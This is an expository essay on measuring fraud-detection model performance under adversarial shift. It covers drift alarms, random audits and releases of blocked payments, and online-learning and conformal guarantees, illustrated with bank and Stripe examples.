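Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) proved in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* that estimating the new accuracy directly, without a worst-case bound, is impossible without assumptions about how the data have changed. Even if a bank perfectly knew the old distribution of inputs and labels and the new distribution of inputs, it could work out an arbitrary classifier's new accuracy only if its assumptions left exactly one possibility for P(y | x), the probability of each label given the input, in the new data.

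Researchers commonly assume either covariate shift or label shift. Under covariate shift, the mix of payments changes, but each kind of payment is fraudulent as often as before. Under label shift, the proportion of fraudulent payments changes, but fraudulent and legitimate payments each look the same as before.

Suppose a bank uses a model that flags every risky payment to a new recipient. Last month, 1,000 of 10,000 risky payments were fraudulent, and the model flagged 1,700 payments, including 800 of the frauds. This month it has flagged 2,400 of 10,000, and the bank has no labels for them yet.

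| | Frauds flagged | Frauds missed | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last month | 800 | 200 | 89.0% |
| This month, under covariate shift | 1,129 | 183 | 85.5% |
| This month, under label shift | 1,600 | 400 | 88.0% |
| This month, if 1,000 thieves all use established recipients | 0 | 1,000 | 66.0% |

The last three rows describe the same unlabelled payments. A method that is right for one row must be wrong for the other two, and more unlabelled payments wouldn't help the bank choose between them.

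Garg and colleagues nevertheless found a method, Average Thresholded Confidence, that often works. If the model makes 102 mistakes on 10,000 test payments, the bank finds the level of confidence that 102 of those payments fall below. It then counts how many new payments fall below the same level. If 300 out of 10,000 do, the estimated error rate is 3%. On a range of image and text datasets, the method's estimates were two to four times as accurate as those from earlier methods. The changes in these datasets included blurred or otherwise corrupted pictures and new types of animal or object. Nobody had designed the changes to make the model confident and wrong.

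Thieves want the model to classify their payments as legitimate with high confidence. If 1,000 thieves each disguise a payment so that the model gives it a 99% probability of being legitimate, all 1,000 payments are likely to fall above the confidence threshold and count as correctly classified. Another common method adds up the model's fraud probabilities, and would estimate only ten frauds among these payments. Solozobov warns that estimates of this second kind typically overstate performance when the relation between inputs and labels changes.

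Thieves also have an incentive to break both of the common assumptions. They profit by moving into kinds of payment that used to be legitimate, which makes fraud more common among those payments and breaks the covariate shift assumption. They also profit by changing how fraud looks, which breaks the label shift assumption. The bank could instead try to predict their response from what each disguise costs them, as in the spam game that Dalvi and colleagues described. That prediction would depend on the bank's estimate of the thieves' costs, which unlabelled payments can't confirm either.

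### What drift alarms compare

Many companies settle for a drift alarm, which doesn't estimate accuracy but warns when new data look different from old data. Financial firms often use the population stability index (PSI). They divide a feature or the model's score into ranges and compare the share of cases in each:

PSI = Σ (new share − old share) · ln(new share / old share)

| Payment amount | Old share | New share |
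|---|---|---|
| Under $50 | 50% | 30% |
| $50 to $200 | 30% | 30% |
| Over $200 | 20% | 40% |

The PSI here is 0.24, and a common rule of thumb treats anything above 0.2 as a significant change.

Two-sample tests instead calculate how likely a difference at least this large would be if both sets of data came from the same distribution. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, for example, compares the shares of old and new payments that fall below each amount and finds the largest gap. To test many features at once, Tan, Shih and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible and Efficient Drift Detection without Labels*, split the data into batches. They measure the distances from batches of training data to batches of known, unchanged data and to batches of new data, then test whether the two sets of distances differ. Tan and colleagues, who work at American Express, state that without labels a company can detect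 only changes that involve the inputs.

Fraud is so rare that the PSI may barely change even if every thief changes method. Suppose all 2,000 of the month's frauds move from payments over $200 to payments under $50, and honest customers behave as before. The bank handles a million payments, so the share of payments in each of these two ranges changes by only 0.2 percentage points. If the old shares are those in the table, the PSI is about 0.00003, roughly 1/7,000 of the alarm level.

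A Kolmogorov–Smirnov test on a million payments from each month is far more sensitive and can detect a gap of about 0.2 percentage points. But it would also detect equally small changes in how honest people shop, so it would raise an alarm nearly every month. If thieves copy the amounts, times and recipients of ordinary payments closely enough, neither method can detect the fraud.

Attackers can also target drift detectors. Hinder, Vaquet and Hammer (2024), in *Adversarial Attacks for Drift Detection*, showed that common detection methods can miss changes that follow certain patterns. *Handling Adversarial Concept Drift in Streaming Data* (2018) points out that most detectors treat drift as independent of the deployed classifier, although an attacker chooses the change in response to it. Attackers can also benefit from false alarms. According to *Adversarial Concept Drift Detection under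 Poisoning Attacks for Robust Data Stream Mining* (2020), adversarial drift is especially dangerous where labels are scarce, because it can make the defender waste them.

### How well the alarms predict lost accuracy

Kalný, Jureček and Stamp (2026), in *Detecting Concept Drift in Evolving Malware Families Using Rule-Based Classifier Representations*, tested whether measures of drift predict a later loss of accuracy. For each of the six largest malware families in EMBER2024, a collection of files assembled by Joyce and colleagues, they trained a small decision tree on each two-month window to distinguish that family from harmless files. They then measured how much the tree's rules changed between windows and compared this with the change in accuracy in the next window.

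The correlation was weak, with the best measures averaging about 0.2. It also varied widely between families. One measure had a correlation of 0.8 with the change in accuracy for one family and −0.85 for another, so bigger changes in the rules went with opposite changes in accuracy for the two families. With two-week windows, the best average was only 0.109. The best average was higher, at 0.419, when the trees had to tell two malware families apart, but a company protecting its computers mainly needs to tell malware from harmless files.

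These correlations come from a small number of windows, so they are imprecise. Accuracy also stayed around 98% for four of the six families, so there was little loss of accuracy to predict. On the other hand, Kalný and colleagues reported the best of several measures, which tends to make the results look stronger. Training a new tree for each window requires labels, so a company without labels can't use most of their measures.

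Solozobov tested four monitors that don't use labels. He trained a simple credit model on loans from 2008 and ran the monitors on 1.37 million loans from the next ten years. In one scenario he left the inputs unchanged but reversed up to 25% of the labels, so that some repaid loans counted as defaults and some defaults as repaid. None of the monitors' readings changed. This was inevitable because they don't use labels, but it shows how much the model's measured accuracy could change without setting off an alarm.

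In the loan data, all four monitors were also above their alarm levels every year from 2012 to 2018, even before Solozobov altered anything, because borrowers and lending standards had changed since 2008. The alarms therefore couldn't signal any further change. A lender that updated its comparison data each year would probably have had fewer alarms.

Solozobov ran a similar test on 590,540 online purchases. The monitors detected every case in which he added random noise to the inputs, but none in which he relabelled frauds as legitimate without changing the inputs, even when this cut the recorded fraud rate to 0.2%. A combined health score for the last month was 0.294 with or without the relabelling. With relabelling, a version of the score that used the labels fell from 0.167 to 0.008.

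Studies outside finance have also found that monitors can miss failures and raise false alarms. In *Causal Parametric Drift Simulation* (2026), a classifier's precision on simulated mental-health data fell from 0.78 to below 0.70, and no monitor that worked without labels reliably detected the drop. In *Label-Free Performance Monitoring of Wireless Foundation Models* (2026), an alarm based on changes in the inputs went off in 43% of periods in one setting where the model was still working well, but in only 13% of periods in another where it was doing badly. A monitor that tracked the model's estimation error did much better, catching 96% of the degraded cases with false alarms in 8% of the others, averaged over five periods.

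Drift alarms remain useful for detecting faults that nobody is trying to hide, but the bank learns very little about fraud from the absence of an alarm. If a software update starts recording amounts in cents instead of dollars, the PSI will jump the same day, months before the bank has enough labels to notice the fault.

### Auditing accepted payments

To measure accuracy without assumptions about the shift, the bank needs labels for some of its new payments. *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* (2026) explains that if neither the delay nor the choice of labelled cases depends on the model or the true label, an estimate from the available labels is merely out of date. Otherwise, it can be biased. The bank can avoid this bias by checking a random sample of payments instead of only those the model flags.

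Random audits of accepted payments are expensive because so few are fraudulent. In the payment example, 200 of the 988,220 payments the model accepts are fraudulent, so an audit of 10,000 would find about two. The bank would have to check around 100,000 to find 20, and even then its estimate of missed fraud could easily be wrong by 40%.

A smaller audit can still reveal a collapse in fraud detection. If thieves get all 2,000 frauds past the model, the same audit of 10,000 accepted payments will find about 20 frauds instead of two, a difference that would almost never arise by chance. Accuracy would again barely change, so the bank should track the number of frauds the audit finds.

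The bank can reduce the cost by checking risky-looking payments more often, as long as every accepted payment has some known chance of selection. A fraud with a 10% chance of selection then counts as ten, and one with a 0.1% chance counts as a thousand. But a well-disguised fraud has a low score, so the audit will rarely include it, and when it does, that one case will greatly change the estimate.

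### Releasing some blocked payments at random

To get outcomes for blocked payments, the bank can let a few through at random and wait. If payment i has a probability pᵢ of release, and yᵢ is 1 if it proves fraudulent and 0 otherwise, then

estimated frauds among blocked payments = Σ yᵢ / pᵢ, summed over the released payments

Statisticians call this inverse-probability weighting. A fraud with a 1% chance of release is missing from the sum 99 times out of 100 and counts as 100 the other time, so on average it counts as one. The estimate is therefore right on average whatever the thieves do, if the bank knows the release probabilities and eventually learns the outcomes.

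The model in the payment example blocks 11,780 payments a month. If the bank releases 1% of them, about 118 go through and about 18 turn out to be fraudulent. Each of these represents 100 fraudulent payments, so the bank estimates that it blocked 1,800. The 95% interval is roughly 1,800 ± 770 (about 1,030 to 2,570). This assumes that the bank releases exactly 118 payments. If it instead decides separately whether to release each payment, the number released also varies, and the margin rises to about 830.

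The estimated precision is 15.3%, with a range from 9% to 22%. This range is wide, but it is enough to show that the bank in the earlier example, which measured its precision at 74.6% by counting every block without a complaint as a success, was far too high. The recall estimate is more precise. If the bank knows from complaints and audits that it missed 200 frauds, its recall is between about 84% and 93%.

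Releasing more payments narrows the margin, but slowly. The cost in the table assumes a loss of $500 for each fraud.

| Share released | Payments released | Frauds released | Monthly cost | Margin on the 1,800 frauds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 118 | 18 | $9,000 | ± 770 |
| 5% | 589 | 90 | $45,000 | ± 340 |
| 10% | 1,178 | 180 | $90,000 | ± 240 |

The bank could also keep releasing 1% and combine six months of results, which would cut the margin of error from 43% of the estimate to about 17%. But the thieves may change their methods during those months, in which case the combined figure would average several different situations.

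### How Stripe did it

In a talk published in 2018, Michael Manapat, a manager at Stripe, which processes online payments for other businesses, explained why the company needed this practice (Manapat, in *Counterfactual Evaluation of Machine Learning Models*). In his account, Stripe trained a fraud model on payments from 2013, and it did well on payments held back for validation. When the company repeated the process a year later with the same features and algorithm, the results were much worse.

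The drop was so large because the first model had been blocking payments for a year, so the frauds it recognised were missing from the new data. A common guess was that the criminals had adapted. Manapat said that they do adapt, but that this didn't explain such a large drop. Other companies could also blame criminals for a change that their own model caused.

Stripe's simplest solution was to release 5% of the payments it would otherwise have blocked and give each a weight of 20. Manapat illustrated this with made-up numbers. Out of a million payments, the model would block 100,000, and the company releases 5,000 of them. If 4,000 of these turn out to be fraudulent, the model would have caught an estimated 80,000 frauds. If another 10,000 frauds turn up among the payments it accepted, its estimated recall is 80,000 out of 90,000, or 89%.

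A better version releases more payments near the threshold, where the model is least certain, and very few with the highest scores. This gives the company more information for the money it spends on the released fraud. Manapat compared this spending to a budget of $10,000 a month for deliberately allowed fraud. Stripe records the release probability for each payment, so it can use the same results to test other thresholds and new models. It can also train the next model on the released payments with the same weights, which restores the kinds of fraud that the old model had removed from the data.

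Very low release probabilities also make the estimates unstable. A payment released with a chance of 1 in 10,000 has a weight of 10,000, and Manapat showed that Stripe's estimates jumped whenever such a payment entered or left the 90-day period used to calculate them. In the bank's case, a single released fraud with that weight would add five times the month's actual fraud to the estimate.

A thief whose card is declined may try it ten times in a row, and those related payments provide much less information than ten independent ones. Manapat therefore recommended releasing or blocking the whole session, including every attempt the person makes at the checkout.

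### Who pays for the release

Released fraud may cost someone other than the bank money. In the card frauds that Manapat described, the shop loses the goods and has to return the payment. A company that releases fraud to measure its model is therefore experimenting at someone else's expense unless it covers the loss. Refunds may not be enough if, for example, a customer is about to send their savings to a scammer and would suffer a great deal even if the money came back.

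The bank can set the release probability to zero for large payments or vulnerable customers, but its estimate will then leave them out. It could instead choose blocked payments at random and call the customers. The same weights apply, and no fraud has to go through. This works well for stolen cards but less well for scams, in which the victim may insist that the payment is genuine.

Blocking payments also harms customers, because some of the blocked payments are legitimate. About 100 of the 118 payments the bank releases are legitimate, so most of the people affected benefit from the experiment. Lenders face a harder choice, because a randomly approved applicant may take years to default and could be left with debts they can't repay.

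Thieves can exploit the random release of blocked payments if they can try often enough. With a 1% chance of release and $500 to gain, each attempt that would otherwise be blocked is worth $5 on average to a thief. Manapat put the price of a stolen card number at $5 to $20, so a thief who can use each card only once will at best break even. But if the bank draws a new random number for every attempt, ten attempts with the same card have a 9.6% chance of at least one success and are worth about $48 on average. Deciding once for each card removes this advantage, and so does limiting the amount released. The bank must also keep the random choice secret, since a thief who can predict it will attempt only the payments the bank will release.

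A fraud ring could also use the release to poison the bank's labels. Suppose it sends 1,000 payments between its own accounts and the model blocks them all. The bank will release about ten, and nobody will dispute them. With a weight of 100 each, they will count as about 1,000 legitimate payments when the bank trains its next model. Investigators should check released payments with large weights by hand before anyone trains on them.

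### Training on the model's own predictions

Retraining a model on its own confident predictions, as the malware detector DroidEvolver did, can work if the data change gradually. Suppose honest payments are around $100 and frauds around $900, and the model puts its cut-off halfway between, at $500. When thieves reduce the amount to $700, the model still flags the frauds, and retraining on its own labels lowers the cut-off to $400. When thieves reduce the amount to $500, the model flags those frauds too, and retraining lowers the cut-off to $300. The model would then catch a fraud of $350, which the original would have missed.

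If the thieves switch directly from $900 payments to $350 payments, the model labels the new payments as honest. Retraining on those labels then raises the probability it assigns to $350 payments being honest. A market may change gradually enough for the model to follow, but thieves have no reason to move in small steps.

ADAPT sets different confidence levels for malicious and clean files. Alam and colleagues measured both its gains and its failures. The table gives average monthly F1 scores on two sets of Android apps. Random forest and XGBoost both combine many decision trees.

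| Test apps and model | No retraining | Retrained on its own labels | Retrained on true labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020–2021, random forest | 0.332 | 0.498 | 0.534 |
| 2020–2021, XGBoost | 0.449 | 0.571 | 0.683 |
| 2020–2021, neural network | 0.409 | 0.505 | 0.746 |
| 2013–2018, random forest | 0.468 | 0.672 | 0.789 |
| 2013–2018, XGBoost | 0.665 | 0.732 | 0.855 |
| 2013–2018, neural network | 0.570 | 0.768 | 0.890 |

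On the newer apps, ADAPT raised the F1 score by 9.6 to 16.6 percentage points. That is a large gain for a method that needs no new labels each month, but the best result was still 17.5 points below the best result with true labels. Alam and colleagues also needed some later labels to choose the method's settings, including the confidence levels. They tried 200 combinations on labelled apps from the six months after the training period.

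Other methods of this kind sometimes did far worse than a model that was never retrained. On malicious PDF files, a random forest that was never retrained had an F1 score of 0.980. An adaptive random forest that learned from its own predictions scored 0.297, and an improved version of DroidEvolver scored 0.608. On one set of Windows files, the adaptive forest wrongly flagged 92% of the clean files. Neither method reused the original labelled data when it updated. ADAPT normally does, so it still learns from true labels as well as predicted ones.

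The bank could catch such a failure by testing each retrained model on payments from random audits and releases before deploying it, but only if it keeps the labels for some of those payments out of training.

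## What can be guaranteed when the environment responds

Hoeffding's inequality is of little use to a bank once thieves change their methods, because it assumes that every payment comes from the same distribution. Other guarantees are weaker but hold for any sequence of events, even one chosen by an opponent to do as much damage as possible. Some limit how much worse a strategy can do than the best available alternative, and others limit how often predictions miss over a long period.

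### Weighting methods by their past success

Suppose a bank has ten fraud models and doesn't know which will work best next. For each payment, every model gives a probability of fraud, and the bank's prediction is a weighted average of the ten. When the bank learns the outcome, it scores each model between 0 and 1, depending on how close its probability was to the outcome. Researchers call this prediction with expert advice.

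Spelda and Stritecky set out a version in which a model's weight grows exponentially with its past success:

prediction = Σ wᵢ · pᵢ / Σ wᵢ, with wᵢ = exp(η · Sᵢ) and η = √(8 · ln(m) / (n + 1))

In this formula, m is the number of models, n is the number of past rounds, pᵢ is model i's new prediction and Sᵢ is its total score so far. Suppose two models have total scores of 90 and 80 after 100 payments. Then η is 0.23, and the better model gets 91% of the weight. If the better model gives the next payment a 10% probability of fraud and the other gives it 80%, the bank predicts 16%.

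The bank's regret is the gap between the average score of the best single model and the bank's own average score. For any sequence of events,

regret ≤ 1.78 · √(ln(m) / n)

provided that the loss is convex, meaning that averaging two predictions never costs more than the average of their separate losses. The table gives the bound in percentage points.

| Rounds | 2 models | 10 models | 100 models |
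|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 14.8 | 27.0 | 38.2 |
| 1,000 | 4.7 | 8.5 | 12.1 |
| 10,000 | 1.5 | 2.7 | 3.8 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.15 | 0.27 | 0.38 |

With a fixed η, the total regret over n rounds is at most ln(m)/η + ηn/8. A small η makes the first term large because the bank is slow to favour the better models, while a large η makes the second term large because the bank overreacts to each result.

Copying whichever model has the best record gives no such guarantee. Suppose one model flags every payment, another flags none, and an opponent can see which one the bank is following. The opponent sends an honest payment whenever the bank is about to flag and a fraudulent one whenever it isn't, so the bank is wrong every time. Yet one of the two models is right about each payment, so the better one is right at least half the time. A weighted average of the two models would stay near 50% and score about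 one half on average.

A bank has to either block or accept a payment, so it can't act on an average of the models' predictions. It can instead pick one model at random, with probabilities equal to the weights. The guarantee then applies to the bank's expected score, and only if thieves can't predict which model is picked.

Because fraud is rare, the bound is much weaker than it looks. After a million payments, the bound for ten models is 0.27 percentage points, but only 0.2% of the payments are fraudulent. If the best model were perfect, the bank could miss every fraud and still be within the bound. The bank could avoid this by scoring its models once a week on the share of fraud losses they would have prevented, but 1,000 rounds would then take 19 years.

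### The best available model instead of a reliable one

Spelda and Stritecky argue that in a non-benign environment nobody can justify the inference from test data to the target environment as reliable, meaning likely to be right in future. A statistical justification is circular, as the first section explained, and weakening the i.i.d. assumption doesn't help. The inference would need only that past and future environments are exchangeable, meaning that their order makes no difference to the probabilities, but the claim that they are exchangeable is itself an inference from the observed to the unobserved. That claim is also probably false when thieves change their methods after encountering a model.

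Making no assumptions leads to the no-free-lunch theorem. Suppose a bank sees two new kinds of payment, each of which may be fraudulent or legitimate, so there are four possible combinations. Whatever the bank predicts, it will be right about both kinds in one combination, one kind in two, and neither in one. If all four are equally likely, every method is right half the time on average. *Impossibility Results in AI* (2021) gives the general result that all induction algorithms perform equally under a uniform distribution over problems.

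The theorem treats every combination as equally likely, which amounts to assuming that past payments carry no information about new ones. That is a strong assumption too, so the theorem doesn't show that learning is useless. According to the survey, some methods do better than others once the problem has more structure. But a bank that expects its model to beat guesswork has to rely on such structure, which thieves have an interest in changing. An adversary can also make the model do worse than the theorem's average by picking the one combination in which both predictions are wrong.

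Invariant risk minimisation keeps only the patterns that hold in several training environments, but this doesn't guarantee that they will hold once an environment responds to the model. Suppose a bank finds that large payments to new recipients are a sign of fraud in each of five countries. The pattern held despite the differences between those countries, but in none of them did thieves know that this model would rely on it. Arjovsky and colleagues, who invented the method, hope that such patterns last because they reflect causes. Spelda and Stritecky reply with Hume's point that causal knowledge also comes from experience, so it can't justify expecting the future to resemble the past.

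They therefore replace reliability with optimality, an idea that goes back to the philosopher Hans Reichenbach, who in 1938 compared induction to an operation on a gravely ill patient. The doctor doesn't know whether it will work, but knows that nothing else could. *Identification and Indetermination in the Meta-Inductive Approach to Induction* (Bakshi, 2025) recounts the standard objection that induction isn't always the best available method, because in a chaotic world it would fail but an oracle might still predict perfectly.

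The philosopher Gerhard Schurz answered this objection by applying induction to methods instead of events, which he calls meta-induction. If an oracle keeps being right, someone who weights methods by their past success will soon follow the oracle. The exponential rule is one form of meta-induction, and its regret bound shows that in the long run it does as well as the best method available to it, whatever the world is like.

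On this view, a bank is justified in using a model because it has the best record of those available, even though nothing guarantees that it will keep working. Spelda and Stritecky recommend public records of how models perform in deployment, since nobody can learn from results that companies keep private. For fraud models, publishing these records would also show thieves which defences work. Spelda and Stritecky accept that past records count for less against adversaries, and that relying on a model then depends on present assumptions about what those adversaries will do.

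### Poor candidates and late labels

The best available model may still be bad. If the best of ten models catches only 20% of a new type of scam, a strategy that matches it lets the other 80% succeed. Schurz's theorem holds even when every method is unreliable. The remedy is to add better models, which weakens the guarantee only slightly. An eleventh model raises the bound after 1,000 rounds from 8.5 to 8.7 points.

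The regret bound also compares the bank with the best single model over the whole period. If thieves change methods every few months, each model may work well for a while but poorly on average, in which case matching the best of them is a weak guarantee. Lee and Zrnic's guarantee for retraining uses a stricter comparison, with the best model at each moment, but it weakens the more that model changes.

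Late labels make the bound much looser. Suppose the bank scores its models daily but learns the outcomes 90 days later. It can run 90 copies of the weighting strategy and use them in turn, one per day, so that the outcome of each copy's last prediction is known before it predicts again. Each copy then learns from only one day in 90, which multiplies the bound by √90. With ten models, the bound is 81 points after 1,000 days and still 26 points after 10,000 days, or 27 years.

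Spelda and Stritecky acknowledge that delays increase regret in the short run but argue that the long-run result still holds. This is true for any fixed delay, but a bank has to survive the short run to benefit from it.

The bank must also be able to score every model on every payment. It can do this for blocked payments only by estimating their outcomes from audits or random releases.

### When thieves respond to the choice of model

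Regret has a deeper problem when an opponent responds to the choices it measures. Suppose a bank chooses between model A and model B each week, and a fraud ring decides how hard to attack after seeing which one the bank used the week before. After a week of A, the ring attacks so heavily that the bank loses $100,000 whichever model it uses next. After a week of B, the ring mostly goes elsewhere and the bank loses $10,000 whichever model it uses.

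| Comparison | Weekly loss |
|---|---|
| The bank uses A every week | $100,000 |
| The bank uses B this week, but the ring still responds to A | $100,000 |
| The bank has used B from the start | $10,000 |

A bank that always uses A loses $90,000 a week more than it needs to, but it has zero regret by the ordinary definition because B would have lost just as much in the same weeks.

Arora, Dekel and Tewari explain in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary* (2012) that ordinary regret describes an impossible situation, in which the opponent responds to one series of choices while the player secretly makes another. An algorithm can even get low regret by provoking the opponent into making every option equally bad, so low regret doesn't necessarily mean the algorithm performed well.

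They propose policy regret instead. Let f_t be the loss in round t, which may depend on all the player's choices x₁ to x_t. Over T rounds,

ordinary regret = max over y of E[ Σ f_t(x₁, …, x_t) − f_t(x₁, …, x_{t−1}, y) ]

policy regret = E[ Σ f_t(x₁, …, x_t) ] − min over y of Σ f_t(y, …, y)

Policy regret compares the player's loss with the loss they would have had by choosing one fixed action in every round, taking into account how the opponent would have responded to that action. Standard regret makes the same comparison but keeps the opponent's actual moves fixed. The difference between the two resembles the one between optimal and stable models in performative prediction.

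Arora and colleagues proved that no algorithm can guarantee low policy regret against every adaptive opponent. In their proof, the opponent picks an action that the player has probability p of choosing first. If the player starts with that action, they lose 1 in every later round, whatever they do. Otherwise they lose nothing. The player's expected loss over T rounds is therefore about pT, while someone who had always chosen another action would lose nothing. With two actions, at least one has a p of one half or more, so the opponent can make the expected loss at least about T/2. The player's ordinary regret is still zero, because every action brings the same loss within a given round.

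A guarantee becomes possible if the opponent remembers only the player's last m choices. The player then keeps each action for a batch of τ rounds, with τ larger than m, and learns only from the batch's average loss. The opponent's response to the previous action affects only the first m rounds of each batch. If the original algorithm has a regret of R(J) over J rounds, then

policy regret ≤ τ · R(T/τ) + Tm/τ + τ

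Longer batches reduce the effect of old choices but leave fewer batches to learn from. With a fixed number of actions, the best batch length gives a policy regret that grows like T^(2/3) over T rounds, compared with T^(1/2) for ordinary regret. Halving the average policy regret therefore takes eight times as many rounds, compared with four times as many for ordinary regret.

In practice this may be too slow to help a bank. Suppose the bank chooses between two models each week and thieves remember the last four weeks. With EXP3, a standard algorithm that uses only the results of the chosen action, the bound after ten years is at best 82% of the worst possible loss. The bank may do much better than that, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

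*Learning in Markov Games with Adaptive Adversaries* (2024) studies games in which each action also changes the situation the players face next. Low policy regret is hard to achieve in these games, even against an opponent with no memory, if the opponent's way of responding can change over time. *Minimax-Optimal Policy Regret in Partially Observable Markov Games* (2026) therefore assumes that the opponent has limited memory and a fixed rule for responding. Thieves who learn new techniques violate the assumption of a fixed rule. *Compliance Moral Hazard and the Backfiring Mandate* (2026) assumes that the adversary can respond only after a delay, but it bounds ordinary regret rather than policy regret.

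This weakens the argument for optimality in fraud detection, because Schurz's bound is also a bound on ordinary regret. If thieves study the model a bank is using, its record gets worse while those of the unused models stay good. The bank may then move to a model that looked better only because nobody had attacked it. The bound still holds for the events that happened, but it doesn't show that the bank would have done worse by choosing differently.

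The objection doesn't apply where events don't respond to predictions. Spelda and Stritecky also discuss models that reconstruct past climates or images of distant objects in space, and predictions don't change those climates or objects. As Arora and colleagues note, the two kinds of regret are the same in such cases. A small bank may be close to this situation if thieves mostly design their methods for larger banks.

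### Whether a good record justifies the method that earned it

Schurz wants to use meta-induction to answer Hume, and this requires a second step. Methods that project past patterns forward have so far done much better than alternatives such as clairvoyance, so meta-induction favours them. Schurz concludes that we are justified in using them.

Sterkenburg (2019), in *The Meta-Inductive Justification of Induction*, thinks this argument comes remarkably close to succeeding but justifies induction only "for now", because the weights may change later. Henderson (2023), in *Crossing Levels*, argues that it doesn't justify induction even for now, because meta-induction and ordinary induction are different methods that happen to agree at present. A method isn't justified just because it agrees with a justified one, as when a coin toss happens to match a careful scientific prediction.

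Henderson's objection matters in practice because a fraud model that currently has 95% of the weight has no guarantee of its own. If the bank drops the other nine models to save money, it also loses the regret bound, because it can no longer shift weight to them when thieves find a way past the one it kept.

Bakshi points out that a track record can't single out one method, because many methods with the same record so far will make different predictions later. For example, two fraud models may have classified every payment the same way until now, but one would approve payments from a new app and the other would block them. Schurz prefers simpler methods in such cases. Bakshi replies that expecting simpler methods to succeed is an inductive assumption, so the argument is circular again.

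A bank can tolerate some of this uncertainty by giving both models equal weight at first and adjusting the weights when the models diverge. But it can't include every possible method. Over n payments there are 2ⁿ possible series of yes-or-no predictions. If the bank includes them all, the regret bound is 148 percentage points however large n becomes, which is uninformative because regret can't exceed 100. The guarantee is useful only after someone has chosen a limited set of plausible models, and that choice depends on beliefs about fraud.

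*Why and how to construct an epistemic justification of machine learning?* (2024) is a later paper by the two proponents of the optimality argument. It looks for a justification in such beliefs, drawing on the philosopher John Norton's material theory of induction, in which facts about a particular subject justify inferences about it. Bakshi gives Norton's example of Marie Curie, who inferred the crystal form of radium chloride from that of barium chloride. A principle of crystallography supported the inference, although it had no long record of success.

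For a bank, the relevant facts might include how stolen money reaches a thief or what a copied card can't do. These facts can support a prediction about a new kind of fraud before any model has a track record on it. But they can also change, as they did when criminals learned to talk customers into giving up their passcodes.

### Prediction sets that adjust to their own misses

Conformal prediction gives a set of likely answers instead of a single one. Suppose the company that forecasts house prices orders its last 99 errors by size and uses the 90th smallest as the margin on either side of its next forecast. If the new error is exchangeable with the old ones, it is equally likely to take any of 100 places in the order, so it has a 90% chance of falling within the margin. Once the company's forecasts start to move the market, errors may grow, and the range may miss the actual price much more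 than 10% of the time.

Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, correct for this by widening the range after each miss and narrowing it after each success. If α is the target miss rate, the company uses a working rate α_t in its place and updates it each round:

α_{t+1} = α_t + γ · (α − err_t)

where err_t is 1 after a miss and 0 otherwise, and γ sets the size of the steps. With α at 0.1 and γ at 0.005, a miss lowers the working rate by 0.0045 and a success raises it by 0.0005. The rate therefore stays level only if there are nine successes for every miss.

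The working rate can't drift away for long. If it falls below zero, the set includes every possible answer, so the next prediction can't miss and the rate rises again. If it goes above 1, the set is empty and must miss, so the rate falls. Because the total change in the rate is limited, so is the total excess of misses. After T rounds,

| share of misses − α | ≤ (max(α₁, 1 − α₁) + γ) / (γT)

With these settings and a starting rate of 0.1, the bound after T rounds is 181/T, which is 18.1 percentage points after 1,000 rounds and 1.8 after 10,000 (about 40 years of daily stock prices). The proof assumes nothing about how the outcomes are generated, so the bound holds even if an opponent chooses them after seeing the prediction set.

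Gibbs and Candès tested the method on the daily volatility of 12 stocks. They chose four to present in detail because a version with a fixed miss rate clearly failed on them. For Fannie Mae, the fixed version failed during the 2008 financial crisis. The adaptive method's coverage, averaged over two-year periods, differed from 90% by no more than chance would explain, and the method did well on all 12 stocks. The test shows that the method copes with drift, but traders in those years weren't responding to the method.

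The guarantee covers only the average over time. *Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025) describes this as weaker than the usual guarantee. A method that is right on every quiet day can meet it even if it is wrong on every day of a crash. In the payment example, the method is allowed to be wrong on 10% of payments, and these could include every fraudulent one, since only 0.2% of payments are fraudulent.

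Prediction sets can also meet their coverage target without being useful. A company could list every possible answer in nine rounds and none in the tenth, and its coverage would be exactly 90%. *Online Conformal Prediction with Adversarial Semi-bandit Feedback via Regret Minimization* (2026) therefore also aims to keep the sets small. An opponent who can't stop the sets from containing the correct answer may still make them too large to act on.

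The method of Gibbs and Candès also needs the true answer after every round. *Online Conformal Prediction for Non-Exchangeable Panel Data* (2026) proves that a related method maintains long-run coverage when feedback arrives with a limited delay, but the bounds loosen as the longest delay grows. *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Delayed Feedback* (2026) argues that the length of the delay matters less than whether old feedback is still useful for the current prediction. For example, a three-month-old fraud label may describe a method that thieves have abandoned.

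*Online Conformal Prediction Beyond Feedback* (2026) proves coverage against an adversary when the true label arrives only with a fixed probability. A bank that audits payments at random is in a similar position.

Another approach is to calibrate for the data that a model's own deployment will produce. *Performative Risk Control* (2025) looks for the most aggressive decision threshold that keeps the expected loss below a limit, even though moving the threshold changes the data. *Conformal Prediction at Performative Equilibrium* (2026) considers a company that has retrained its model until it is nearly stable. The coverage guarantee then still holds, but it is weaker by a small amount that depends on how far the model is from stability and on L, the strength of the response.

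The number of cases needed for calibration grows by a factor of 1/(1 − L)², where L is the response strength. A response strength of 0.5 requires four times as many cases, and one of 0.9 requires 100 times as many. This guarantee may be useful in a market that settles down after a few forecasts, but it is much less useful to a bank whose opponents keep looking for new methods.

### What a robustness certificate covers

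A certificate of robustness is a proof that no change within a stated limit will alter a model's prediction for a particular input. For an input x and a limit r,

f(x′) = f(x) for every x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ r

where ‖x′ − x‖ is the distance between the two inputs. The limit can also be a sum of money. In the earlier example of a model that adds up points, the cheapest of three possible changes that would get the thief's transfer through cost $60. The bank could therefore certify that no combination of those changes costing less than $60 would succeed.

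For neural networks, a common method is randomised smoothing. The model classifies many copies of an input, each with different random noise, and the most common class becomes the prediction. Suppose the noise is normally distributed with standard deviation σ, and the model would assign that class to a share p of all possible noisy copies, where p is more than half. Then no change to the input smaller than σ · Φ⁻¹(p) can alter the prediction, where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal cumulative distribution function. If p is 99%, the limit is 2.33σ. More noise raises the limit but makes the inputs harder to classify.

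A certificate covers every attack within its limit, including those nobody has thought of, which is a great advantage over testing with known attacks. But the certificate shows only that the prediction is stable, and a wrong prediction can be stable too. If a thief has already disguised a payment to look thoroughly ordinary, the model will label it legitimate and the bank can certify that label.

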